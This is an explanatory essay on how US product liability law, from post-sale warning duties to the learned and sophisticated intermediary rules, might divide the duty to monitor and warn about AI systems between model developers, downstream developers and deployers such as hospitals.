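# Dividing the duty to monitor AI systems between developers and deployers

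## Developers, deployers and the duty to monitor and warn

The duty to warn is a supplier's legal duty to tell people about dangers in its product that it knows of or should know of. Monitoring means collecting and examining evidence of how a product behaves once people are using it. Without monitoring, a supplier may not learn of a danger until somebody gets hurt. Many products pass through several firms before they reach the person they can injure, and courts have been deciding for more than a century which firm must monitor and which must warn. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise the same problem, because the firm that trains a model is often not the firm that puts it to use.

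A hospital might buy a triage assistant, a program that reads a nurse's notes on arriving patients and suggests how urgently a doctor should see each one. A small software firm built the assistant on a much larger company's language model. The larger company is the developer of the model. The software firm is a downstream developer because it turned another firm's model into a product, and to the hospital it is also the developer of the assistant. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. (EU law has its own definitions of these roles and calls the developer the "provider".) The patients deal only with the hospital and may not know that a model ranked them. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a similar chain in which a firm makes a tool that checks lung X-rays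 for cancer, buys a voice-recognition model to transcribe doctors' comments, and sells the result to a hospital.

### Four tasks inside "monitoring"

People use "monitoring" for at least four jobs: noticing that something has gone wrong, working out why, warning those at risk, and correcting or withdrawing the system.

Suppose the assistant starts to rate chest pain as less urgent when the notes record that the patient spoke through an interpreter. Hospital staff will see it when a patient ranked as low urgency collapses in the waiting room, and the hospital's records show what happened to that patient afterwards. But one hospital might have two such cases in a year, which could be bad luck. The software firm has forty hospitals as customers, so it could see a pattern if the hospitals reported their cases to it.

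Finding the cause is harder. The fault might come from the hospital's note-taking form, the software firm's instructions to the model, or an update the model's developer made last month, and none of the three can examine all of these alone. Telling the people affected requires knowing who they are. The hospital has the patients' names, the software firm has a list of hospitals, and the model's developer has perhaps only a list of business customers. To correct the fault, the hospital can switch the assistant off and the software firm can change the model's instructions, but if the fault lies in the model, only its developer can retrain it.

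So the firm that notices a fault will often not be the firm that can repair it. Brown concludes that deployers need information from the firms above them in the chain and a channel for reporting problems to whichever supplier can fix them. Small businesses that serve customers directly may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk themselves. Brown's paper is a quick literature review and does not measure how often such channels fail. Its argument still exposes a weakness in a common kind of contract term. A clause that makes the hospital "responsible for monitoring" can assign it the job of noticing faults but cannot give it the means to find their cause.

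### The American law of warnings

An injured patient can sue firms further up the chain because of a change in the law that began with a 1916 case about a car. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that in the 19th century, a person hurt by a product could usually sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. The New York Court of Appeals departed from this rule in *MacPherson v. Buick*, where a car buyer sued the manufacturer rather than the dealer. Buick had bought the car's wheels from a reputable maker. According to the case summary in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, Buick still had to inspect them, because the maker of a finished product must put its parts through ordinary tests. On this reasoning, the software firm in the triage example would struggle to defend itself by citing the reputation of the model's developer. A contract between the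 two firms can decide which of them ends up paying, but not whether an injured patient, who never agreed to it, has a claim.

A missing warning is one of three kinds of product defect, alongside mistakes in manufacture and dangerous designs. Under the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), every firm in the chain of distribution has a duty to warn of risks that are "known or knowable" given the medical and scientific knowledge available. LawShelf, a legal education site, explains that courts expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know and what reasonable testing of the product would have revealed, so a firm cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to test.

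Claimants in California can bring a warning claim in negligence, strict liability or both. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the seller failed to take reasonable care, so the seller wins if a prudent firm might also have left out the warning. In strict liability, the seller's prudence is no defence, and the seller is liable if the risk was knowable, a warning was feasible and its absence caused the injury. Suppose the software firm's own tests had shown the interpreter problem, but the firm had judged it too rare to mention. A jury that found this judgment reasonable would reject the negligence claim but could still uphold the strict liability claim.

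### Warning after the sale

These rules concern the moment when the product leaves the seller. Many dangers come to light later, and section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, is the usual reference point for those. A Restatement is a treatise in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, sets out the rules it finds in a field's court decisions. It is not binding, and state courts choose which parts to adopt. New Hampshire's Supreme Court, for instance, rejected the same Restatement's test for defective designs.

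Section 10 makes a seller liable for harm that follows from its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable person in the seller's position would have warned. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The seller knows of a substantial risk to people or property, or reasonably ought to.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can fairly assume that they do not know of the risk already.
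3. A warning can get through to them, and they can do something about it.
4. The risk is serious enough to be worth the burden of warning.

A judge has to check that there is evidence for all four before a jury may hear the claim, because warning past customers is usually a large undertaking.

*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 decision of the federal district court in New Hampshire, shows how the conditions apply in a chain much like the hospital's. Textron, a golf car manufacturer, sold a car to its dealer in 2001. The dealer leased it to a speedway for a race weekend in 2006, and Roderick Jenks fell off the back and was seriously injured. The only warning against riding there was on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it. Jenks's side offered evidence that Textron had known of the danger for years. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a fall from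 the back of another Textron car had written to ask the company to put a warning there. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details and apparently told nobody else in the company. Textron added the warnings in 2008.

Textron argued that Jenks and the speedway already understood the danger. The judge answered that the second condition concerns what a reasonable seller would assume about users, not what the victim knew. He let the claim go to trial without deciding whether Textron was liable. Still, the evidence shows how a firm can receive a report and fail at monitoring because the person who opens the letter is not the person who decides on warnings.

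In the hospital case, the conditions imply that different firms should warn different recipients. The model's developer cannot identify the patients, and a patient with chest pain could do little with a notice about ranking errors. The software firm can reach every hospital on its list, and a hospital can have a nurse recheck the rankings. Courts already accept this sort of division. According to a *William Mitchell Law Review* article on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), the reasonableness test may require one firm in a chain to warn but not another. A retailer who doesn't know of a danger may owe no warning, but once the retailer learns of it, the same four conditions apply.

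Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, notes that Illinois rejects any duty to warn after the sale, and cites a 2011 decision in favour of Ford. The New Hampshire judge, however, listed more than a dozen decisions from other jurisdictions that accept the duty in some form.

### Known dangers and undiscovered ones

To warn of a danger it already knows about, a firm needs only a letter or a label and some effort to find the right recipients. To discover an unknown danger, it must decide to look and have the data and staff to do so. American courts have said a good deal about the duty to warn of known dangers but much less about the duty to discover unknown ones.

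In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993), the Supreme Court of Kansas considered whether a manufacturer must warn buyers about a danger it discovers after the sale. A farmer bought a field cultivator in 1977. Its folding steel wings could drop when someone pulled out a locking pin, but the maker had no report of such an accident at the time. By 1983 it knew of injuries, and later in the decade it learned that a competitor, Deere, was fitting a safety device to similar machines already on farms. It chose not to do the same. In 1990 a wing fell on the farmer's son. The court, which assumed the son's account of the facts was true, held that a maker who learns of a life-threatening hazard after the sale must take reasonable steps to warn buyers it can readily trace. In some circumstances a notice to its dealers might be enough. The maker had objected that such a duty would punish firms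 for building machines that last. The court partly addressed this objection by not requiring makers to announce mere improvements in safety technology and by making the duty in each case depend on factors such as the gravity of the harm, the number of people affected and the cost of finding them.

That cost can be large. In an Iowa case about a Wil-Rich cultivator, reproduced on Justia, the company knew by 1987 of accidents and of Deere's warning campaign, but did not start warning owners until 1994, mainly because it could not easily trace them. The jury awarded about $2 million, a quarter of it in punitive damages, and the company appealed.

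Kansas judges, however, refused to impose any duty to retrofit or recall products, reasoning that recalls are a job for government agencies. Section 11 of the Restatement likewise makes a seller liable over a recall only if a law or regulation requires one, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and handles it carelessly. Part of the reasoning is the burden of retrieving thousands of machines from farms. This is a weaker objection when a model runs on its developer's own computers, because one change can reach every customer at once. The objection still applies in full to an open-weight model, since anyone may have copied its published parameters.

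The legal duty to discover dangers is weaker. In *Post-Sale Duties*, a guide from the insurer Medmarc, product-safety lawyer Kenneth Ross says that judge-made law does not require manufacturers to monitor their products constantly in the field, though they may not ignore what they learn from complaints, warranty returns, lawsuits and the internet. According to the article on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a federal court in Minnesota took a similar view in a 1989 case about a contraceptive device. Under that view, a manufacturer with no information about a danger need not keep testing, but once credible reports come in, it should test to find out how far the danger extends, and then warn or recall.

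Reports of failures may prove little on their own. In *Linert v. Foutz*, a police officer suffered severe burns when a drunk driver struck his Ford patrol car from behind at around 100 miles an hour. His lawyers pointed to six earlier fires with a similar cause. The Ohio Supreme Court found this too little evidence to support a claim for failure to warn after the sale, partly because nobody had shown how many such cars were on the road. It also set aside evidence that Ford had known of a fire risk before it sold the car, because that evidence belonged to the separate claim about warnings at the time of sale, which the jury had already rejected. Similarly, if a hospital reports six bad rankings by the triage assistant, the software firm learns something, but it can't conclude much without comparing that number with all the rankings the assistant has produced.

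This difference between telling and discovering also matters in the law on relying on others to warn. Courts often let a drug company rely on doctors to inform patients, or a supplier of raw materials rely on an expert buyer to inform its workers, usually because the doctor or buyer already knows of the danger or has received a proper warning. That justification is harder to apply to a danger nobody has found. Sharkey argues that AI developers should carry the heavier duty and may not test a model before release and then ignore what happens in use. Her best support comes from drugs and medical devices, where federal rules already require companies to monitor their products after they go on sale. It is unclear whether courts will extend this duty to AI. They would first have to accept that a model counts as a "product", which she concedes is difficult under the traditional definitions.

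### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Lawyers and economists have a general principle for assigning such duties. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The standard reason for the duty to warn after a sale is a version of this principle. *Recovering Under the Theory of Failure to Issue Post-Sale Warnings* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004) states that a manufacturer is better placed than buyers and users to learn what goes wrong with its products.

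Some invented figures show why it matters who is liable. Suppose the interpreter fault would cause $1 million of harm a year across all forty hospitals. The hospitals could catch it by having doctors recheck every ranking, at a total cost of $1.5 million. The software firm could catch it for $200,000 by comparing results across its customers. If the hospitals are liable, paying for the injuries costs them less than preventing them, so the injuries continue. If the software firm is liable, it spends the $200,000 and the injuries stop. The hospitals could in principle pay the firm to do the checking, but they would have to suspect the fault first.

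However, the software firm in the example can compare results only if the hospitals record what happened to their patients and send it that information, and a hospital that bears none of the cost of a failure has less reason to do so. Both sides have to take care, and a rule that puts all the liability on one gives the other less reason to do so. American courts can deal with this by holding each firm to its own duty and then dividing the liability between them. In *Jenks*, the speedway and Textron each claimed contribution from the other, alongside the injured man's own claims.

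A deployer may also be what economists call judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a small clinic with $2 million in assets uses the same assistant and has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the clinic can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. Monitoring that removed the risk for $100,000 a year would be well worth it for the patients, but the clinic has no financial reason to buy it.

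One response is to require insurance. Another is to hold firms further up the chain liable as well. Sharkey quotes California's Supreme Court supporting suits against component makers for a similar reason, because a component maker may be the only firm in the chain that an injured person can reach. But a model developer that never sees the clinic's patients could compensate them and still do little to prevent the next injury, unless it made proper monitoring by the clinic a condition of supplying the model.

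## Prescription drugs and surgical robots: when warning the doctor is enough

Drug companies, like the developers of language models, rarely meet the people their products can hurt. Under the learned intermediary rule, which almost every American state applies to prescription drugs, a company meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctors who prescribe the drug. The rule also covers many medical devices. It settles who delivers the warning, but the company must still collect reports of side effects, study them and keep the warning up to date.

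### An arthritis drug and a late letter

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit that later courts usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, an arthritis drug, every day for about four years, until December 1962. The drug destroys part of the retina in a small percentage of patients, and nobody could tell beforehand which patients it would harm. It permanently damaged Cornish's sight.

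An article in a British medical journal first described the condition in October 1959, almost a year after Cornish started taking the drug. The manufacturer, Sterling Drug, added the risk to its product cards in 1960. Its salesmen took the cards to doctors, but the jury heard evidence that doctors did not regularly consult them. The company did not write to all doctors about the danger until January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. It said that the link had been too uncertain before then, and that clearing the letter with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, had taken time. The jury found for Cornish, and the appeals court upheld a judgment of $80,000.

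Sterling had argued that it had no duty to warn the few people who were unusually sensitive to its drug. Some courts had accepted this argument for goods sold over the counter, where a label about an allergy does little for a buyer who doesn't know she has it. The judges thought prescription drugs were different because a doctor who knew the early symptoms could look for them and stop the drug in time, particularly when the damage came on slowly. Drug companies now cite the rule to limit what they owe patients, but in the case that gave the rule its name, the doctor's role was a reason for holding the company liable.

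Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature, but the judges rejected this too. Sterling was liable only if it had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, and in that case it was "liable regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done".

Sterling tried a variation on this defence in a second Aralen case, *Schenebeck v. Sterling Drug, Inc*. According to Bright (1970), it argued that its late warning made no difference because the patient's doctor had learned of the danger from another source in time. The appeals court held that this was a question for the jury, which had found for the patient. Her doctor did not see her in person between November 1961 and May 1963, so he was not examining her when he mailed her a refillable prescription in July 1962, whatever he had read about Aralen.

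Later judges explained more fully why a warning should go to the doctor. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge Wisdom described prescribing as an individual judgment that draws on knowledge of both the drug and the patient. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), Justice Groban added that patients cannot evaluate highly technical information alone and might refuse a treatment they need. Warning doctors is also more practical. Sterling could write to the country's doctors, but it would have struggled to find everyone who had Aralen at home.

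Under this rule, a company that has adequately warned the doctor is not liable if the doctor forgets to tell the patient. The patient's claim is then against the doctor. If the company did not adequately warn the doctor, the patient can sue it for that failure, but in California, as Groban makes clear, she cannot argue that it should have warned her directly.

### Vaccines, contraceptives and advertising

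Courts have made exceptions where one of the reasons for the rule does not hold. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* generalizes these exceptions in section 6(d), under which a manufacturer must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has grounds to believe, that doctors and other health workers cannot act on the warning to make the treatment safer.

In the vaccine case before Wisdom, nobody made an individual judgment about the patient. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine. No doctor was present. The vaccine contained weakened live virus, which in rare cases causes the disease, and about two weeks later Anita had polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth had packed a warning leaflet with every ten-dose vial. The nurse had read the leaflet's directions, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings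 on to parents.

Wyeth said it did not know that the clinic would skip the usual safeguards for a prescription drug. But its own expert witness testified that it was common knowledge in the drug industry that most people received the vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics. Judge Wisdom held that a manufacturer must know how its industry's products reach people. Wyeth therefore had to warn the parents itself or make sure that the Texas health department did. An earlier decision about the same vaccine had suggested that a manufacturer could do the latter by requiring the buyer to give the warning.

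The manufacturer had to warn parents even though a warning might frighten some away from a vaccine that had helped reduce American polio cases from 57,879 in 1952 to 33 in 1970. Judge Wisdom agreed that selling the vaccine was justified despite its danger, but the choice to accept that danger belonged to the family. The manufacturer could not make that choice for them or leave it to the health department that bought the vaccine.

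Contraceptive pills do involve a doctor, but the doctor plays a less active role. Carole MacDonald started taking Ortho's pills in 1973, when she was 26, and had a stroke three years later that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. The packaging warned of "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal", and a booklet mentioned clots in the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her gynaecologist but not her. The trial judge set the verdict aside, ruling that a warning to the doctor was enough.

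Massachusetts's highest court reinstated the jury's verdict. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, Justice Abrams (1985) reasoned that a healthy woman usually chooses the pill herself, while her doctor plays a fairly passive role and then sees her once a year. Giving her written information was clearly feasible, since the FDA already required it. The manufacturer therefore had to warn her in writing and advise her to ask a doctor about any concerns. Following the FDA's wording did not automatically satisfy this duty.

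Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that every court but one had applied the ordinary rule to contraceptive pills, and that a doctor must exercise professional judgment before prescribing any drug, even one the patient asks for. Part of the majority's reasoning is too broad, because long gaps between appointments are also common with other drugs, as the second Aralen case shows. The majority's better argument is that the patient is choosing between several acceptable options according to her own preferences, so the decision depends less on the doctor's knowledge.

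The third exception concerns companies that market directly to patients. Wyeth used television and women's magazines to promote Norplant, a set of six hormone capsules that a doctor implants under the skin of the arm. Women who sued in New Jersey said the advertisements praised its convenience but did not mention that removal could be painful and leave scars. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, Justice O'Hern (1999) wrote that the law assumed patients had a trusted family doctor and manufacturers marketed only to doctors, which no longer matched how companies sold drugs. He concluded that a manufacturer that makes claims directly to consumers should not be completely released from the duty to warn them.

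Few courts followed New Jersey's. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm that defends manufacturers, counted New Jersey's decision as the only one to have set the rule aside because of advertising. The Texas Supreme Court refused to do so in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), where a patient at a clinic had watched the manufacturer's video about an infusion drug. Her doctors still had to decide whether to prescribe it. Groban notes that the court also found no evidence that a different warning would have changed what she or her doctors did.

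West Virginia's highest court went furthest in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), declining to adopt the learned intermediary rule for any prescription drug, partly because companies that advertise to patients can also warn them. The state's legislature adopted the rule by statute in 2016.

Advertising seems a weaker ground for an exception than the absence of a doctor at the vaccination clinic. A company can print side effects in a magazine advertisement, but it knows nothing about the reader's other illnesses or medicines. But a warning to the patient need not replace the one to the doctor. The Massachusetts court wanted women to have both, and a company that already pays to reach patients would probably lose little more than some sales by telling them the main risks.

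### Would a better warning have changed anything?

A patient who proves that a manufacturer failed to warn her doctor must also prove that a proper warning would have prevented her injury. Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help. Her doctor gave her 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the head to cause a seizure. She says that the treatment caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not warned her doctor of these risks.

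The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. Somatics argued that this ended the case, and the trial court agreed. A federal appeals court then asked California's Supreme Court what the state's law required.

Groban, writing for a unanimous court, answered that the patient's decision counts too. Himes could succeed by showing that her doctor would have passed a stronger warning on to her, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. Her own statement that she would have refused is not enough, because by trial everyone knows how the treatment turned out. The court accepted that it may be rare for a prudent person to refuse a last resort that a doctor thinks could save her life, and left the federal courts to decide whether this was such a case.

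Boranian (2024), who writes for a blog on the defence of drug and device companies, welcomed the court's decision to leave the basic rule alone but predicted that the new test would lead to "outright speculation". A jury does have to imagine a conversation that never took place and how a stranger would have responded to it. But Somatics's test also relied on a guess, because the doctor had to say what he would have done with information he never received. Boranian has since reported that patients' lawyers are trying to stretch the ruling beyond what the court decided.

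The court left open what happens if the doctor would never have read the warning. According to Somatics's lawyer, Himes's doctor had read none of the material the company sent him. If that defeats a claim, a company could benefit from sending warnings in a form doctors ignore, like Sterling's product cards.

### What the company still has to do

None of these cases allows a company to stop looking for dangers just because doctors are treating the patients. One doctor, like a single hospital using the triage assistant, sees too few patients to recognise a rare problem, while the company can combine reports from thousands of doctors.

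Federal regulations set deadlines for drug companies to report side effects. A company that holds FDA approval for a drug must promptly review every report of a side effect it receives, whether from a patient, a doctor, a scientific journal or a foreign market. If the side effect is serious and not on the label, the company has 15 calendar days to report it to the FDA. It must also investigate and report any new information within 15 days of receiving it. Other side effects go into periodic reports, which are due every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

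The company must revise the label once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard. It can often strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change, so Sterling would find it harder today to say that it was waiting for the regulator. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times.

Generic drugs are an exception, because their manufacturers must use the same label as the brand-name drug and cannot strengthen the warning on their own. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that patients therefore cannot sue generic manufacturers under state law for failing to strengthen a warning. The manufacturers must still report side effects.

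For most drugs, federal law does not require doctors to report side effects, and most of the time they don't. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Such studies estimate how many side effects occurred, for example by searching medical records or following patients closely, and compare that with the number doctors reported. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious side effects went unreported somewhat less often in general practice, where the median was about 80%, but not in hospitals, where it was about 95%.

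At the median reporting rate, a drug that injured 200 people would produce about 12 reports. The company cannot find the true number of injuries by multiplying its reports, because the rate varies widely between drugs, countries and methods of study. It also cannot treat a low number of reports as evidence of safety, so it has to search the medical literature and sometimes run its own studies. The first published account of Aralen's effect on the retina, for example, appeared in a medical journal.

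The drug system gives the company the duty to monitor, but much of the company's evidence depends on doctors who have no duty to provide it. An AI developer that relied on its customers to report failures would have the same weakness, unless its contracts required them to report or it could observe some of the failures itself.

### A robot, a surgeon and a hospital

In the cases so far, the company could warn either a professional or a patient. A hospital differs from both because it buys the equipment and decides which staff may use it. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), Washington's Supreme Court had to decide whether a manufacturer that had warned the surgeon also had to warn the hospital.

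Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci System, a robot that a surgeon controls from a distance to operate through small cuts. Harrison Medical Center bought one and required surgeons to complete two supervised operations before using it alone. Another hospital in the state required three, and a third hospital required four. Experts at the trial said that surgeons did not become confident with the machine until they had done 150 to 250 operations.

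Scott Bildsten had removed between 80 and 100 prostates by open surgery when, in September 2008, he operated with the robot unsupervised for the first time. His patient was Fred Taylor, who had prostate cancer. Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases, to avoid patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or had previously had surgery to the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such surgeries. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not tilt him as advised. During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in Taylor's rectum. Taylor then suffered lung and kidney failure, could no longer walk unaided, and died about four years later.

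Taylor and, after he died, his wife, Josette, settled with the doctors and the hospital and took Intuitive to trial. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The judge had refused to tell the jurors that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, and an appeals court upheld that decision two to one.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Owens relied on Washington's product liability statute, which requires adequate warnings "with the product". The hospital had bought the product, so it should have received the warnings. She also reasoned that a hospital has its own legal duty to check that its surgeons are competent, and it cannot set sensible requirements for a machine whose risks it does not know. She observed that an aircraft manufacturer does not give the manual only to the pilots. The learned intermediary rule did not help Intuitive, because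 a surgeon is an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient but has no duty to pass warnings on to the hospital.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed Harrison a warning but dissented because she thought Josette Taylor could not sue over a duty owed to the hospital. If Intuitive had failed to warn the hospital, the hospital could sue. Taylor had already settled with Harrison over its decision to let Bildsten operate, and Madsen thought she was now trying to recover from Intuitive for the same failure. This is a serious objection, but it would prevent the people the duty is supposed to protect from enforcing it, and would leave enforcement to hospitals, which may not want to sue the supplier of a machine they still use.

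The Washington State Hospital Association also supported Intuitive, even though its members stood to receive more information. It argued that a hospital is not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. Owens agreed that this decision belongs to the doctor but replied that the hospital still has a part in the process. The association may also have worried that hospitals would be easier to blame for ignoring warnings they had on file.

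Even with the duty established, Taylor's widow could have lost the second trial. Bildsten had ignored specific warnings, and Owens held that a jury could consider whether his negligence was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the company of liability. The jury would also have had to believe that Harrison would have acted differently with better information. That is plausible, since a hospital that knew the advice on weight and earlier surgery could have barred new users of the robot from operating on patients the advice covered. But nothing in the opinion proves that Harrison would have done so.

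The surgeon and the hospital can each prevent injuries that the other cannot. A surgeon can refuse to operate on a particular patient, while a hospital can change its training rules for every surgeon and keep records across all of them. In the Taylor trial, the judge excluded a list of 233 robotic operations at Harrison with notes on complications, partly because jurors would not have known which complications were serious without an expert to explain the notes. The hospital could have commissioned an expert analysis of the list, whereas Bildsten was just starting to use the robot and could have learned almost nothing from his own results.

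The same division exists between a company that deploys an AI system and the employees who use it. Suppose the triage assistant shows nurses a warning that its rankings are less reliable for patients who speak through an interpreter. A nurse can recheck one patient, but only the hospital can require a recheck for all such patients, add staff to do it or switch the assistant off. A manager who never uses the program may never see the warning. The reasoning in *Taylor* implies that the software firm should also send it to the hospital. The decision interprets one state's statute and does not bind courts elsewhere, but sending the extra warning would take the firm very little effort.

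### Chatbots behind the doctor and in the doctor's place

In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) apply the learned intermediary rule to AI by separating two situations. In one, the AI assists a clinician, such as when a hospital's record system flags dangerous drug combinations. In the other, a patient asks a chatbot directly.

Some legal scholars think the rule that warning the doctor is enough may still protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient, provided a clinician reviews the AI's suggestion and uses independent judgment. They acknowledge other scholars' doubt about whether a doctor can really mediate if she cannot see how the system reached its answer. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on AI and misdiagnosis, takes this objection further. It argues that the rule depends on the doctor being well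 placed to judge the product's risks for her patient, but when a language model fabricates convincing evidence for a false conclusion, a doctor working under normal time pressure is less able than the developer to detect the fault. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, therefore treats the rule as a useful analogy for AI that cannot be carried over directly.

Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, so lack of insight into the machine's workings cannot be the whole problem. Cornish's doctors needed to know that Aralen could damage the retina, what the first symptoms were and when to stop the drug, but not why the damage occurred. A developer could give doctors similar help by saying which kinds of question its system gets wrong and how to check the answers. A doctor who is told only that "the system may make mistakes" doesn't know what to look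 for. Even a precise warning will not make her an effective safeguard if she doesn't have time to do the check.

When a chatbot advises a patient directly, there is no doctor to warn, just as there was none at the Texas vaccination clinic. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that this removes the basis for protecting the developer. They are more cautious about how the developer would be liable, because courts have not settled whether strict product liability, negligence or some other theory should apply.

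In a study by Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan (2024), ChatGPT told researchers there was no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, and verapamil, a blood pressure drug. In fact, one ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. The study found nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers to questions about drugs incomplete or wrong. Today's models are much more capable, so that figure is a poor guide to how often they make such mistakes now.

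The evidence about patients' behaviour should date less quickly. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults by Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of what it told them. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, about one in three adults had consulted a chatbot about health in the past year. Many of these people are deciding what to do about medicines before any professional has looked at the advice. They may still be better informed than they would otherwise have been, and Etkin and Joralemon accept that chatbots can help patients who cannot see or afford a doctor.

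In their main proposal, Etkin and Joralemon argue that ordinary malpractice law, which compares a doctor with a reasonably prudent colleague, may come to require doctors to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines or symptoms. Clinicians already have to ask what a patient is taking, but that question can miss a drug the patient has stopped because of a chatbot's advice, or one she is thinking of starting. Patients may not volunteer this information. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% said that no patient had ever told them about using AI. Etkin and Joralemon cite no court ruling that imposes such a duty yet, but asking takes a few seconds and could catch a dangerous change of medication.

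Warning the doctor would do less for the next patient. Etkin and Joralemon advise doctors to record how they dealt with a chatbot's advice, but that record stays with the patient's notes. The chatbot's developer may have a copy of the conversation without knowing that the patient later collapsed. The doctor who treats the collapse has no reporting system like the drug company's for telling the developer about it.

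## Raw asbestos sold to an expert manufacturer: when a supplier may rely on its buyer

American courts let the supplier of a dangerous raw material rely on a manufacturer that buys it to warn others, but the supplier must show that its trust was justified. California calls this the sophisticated intermediary rule. A manufacturer may lose sales if it puts a warning on its finished product, whereas a doctor usually has nothing to gain by hiding a drug's side effects from a patient. Most customers of AI developers are businesses, so the sophisticated intermediary rule fits them better than the rule about doctors.

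### An expert buyer and an unlabelled pipe

In the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the manufacturer Johns-Manville. The asbestos went straight from a South African mining company to Johns-Manville's factories. Special Electric earned a commission but never took possession of the asbestos.

Johns-Manville seemed to need little advice about asbestos. It was the oldest and largest maker of asbestos products in the United States, and it had its own research department and an asbestos mine in Quebec. It had known since the 1930s that asbestos was dangerous, and it did not rely on its suppliers for safety information. Even an expert witness for the man who later sued knew of no American company that understood asbestos better.

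Johns-Manville made Transite, an asbestos cement pipe, in Long Beach, California. The recipe did not include crocidolite, but traces got into the pipe because the plant mixed in scrap from other products. Johns-Manville sold the pipe to a distributor, which sold it to another, where William Webb handled it as a warehouseman and truck driver between 1969 and 1979. The pipe shed dust and carried no warning label, and nobody told Webb that the dust could cause cancer. In January 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres.

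A jury found Special Electric liable for failing to warn and assigned it 18% of the fault, with 49% going to Johns-Manville and 33% to others. *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (La Fetra, 2016) gives the award against Special Electric as $900,000. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but an appeals court disagreed, and in 2016 the Supreme Court of California ruled for Webb. In the same decision, it formally adopted the defence that Special Electric had hoped would protect it from liability.

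The jury's split shows that a supplier can be liable for saying nothing even when its buyer is much more to blame. Although Special Electric could not have printed a warning on Johns-Manville's pipe, it could have told Johns-Manville what it was buying.

### What the supplier has to prove

The court took the rule from comments in the second and third Restatements of Torts. A supplier meets its duty to warn people further down the chain if three things are true:

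1. It adequately warned the buyer of the specific danger, or it sold to an expert buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of that danger.
2. It actually relied on the buyer to warn others.
3. That reliance was reasonable.

Because this is a defence, the supplier must prove all of it. The court recognised that direct proof of reliance may be hard to find decades after a sale, so a jury may infer reliance from how the two companies dealt with each other. The jury usually also decides whether the reliance was reasonable, based on how serious the risk was, how likely the buyer was to pass the warning on, and how feasible it was to warn users directly.

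Gravity covers both how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. If the material is extremely dangerous, warning the buyer may not be enough, and the supplier may have to ask how the buyer warns its own customers.

To judge how likely the buyer was to pass on a warning, a jury considers what a reasonable supplier would have known about the buyer's expertise, reputation for care, and ability and willingness to warn. The supplier's case is stronger if the buyer had its own legal duty to warn, as manufacturers in California do, because people may generally assume that others will obey the law. A commercial motive for the buyer to stay silent weakens that case, for instance if a warning about one ingredient would make the whole product harder to sell. A supplier that knows of facts suggesting a substantial risk that the buyer will not warn cannot use the buyer's legal duty as a reason to ignore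 them.

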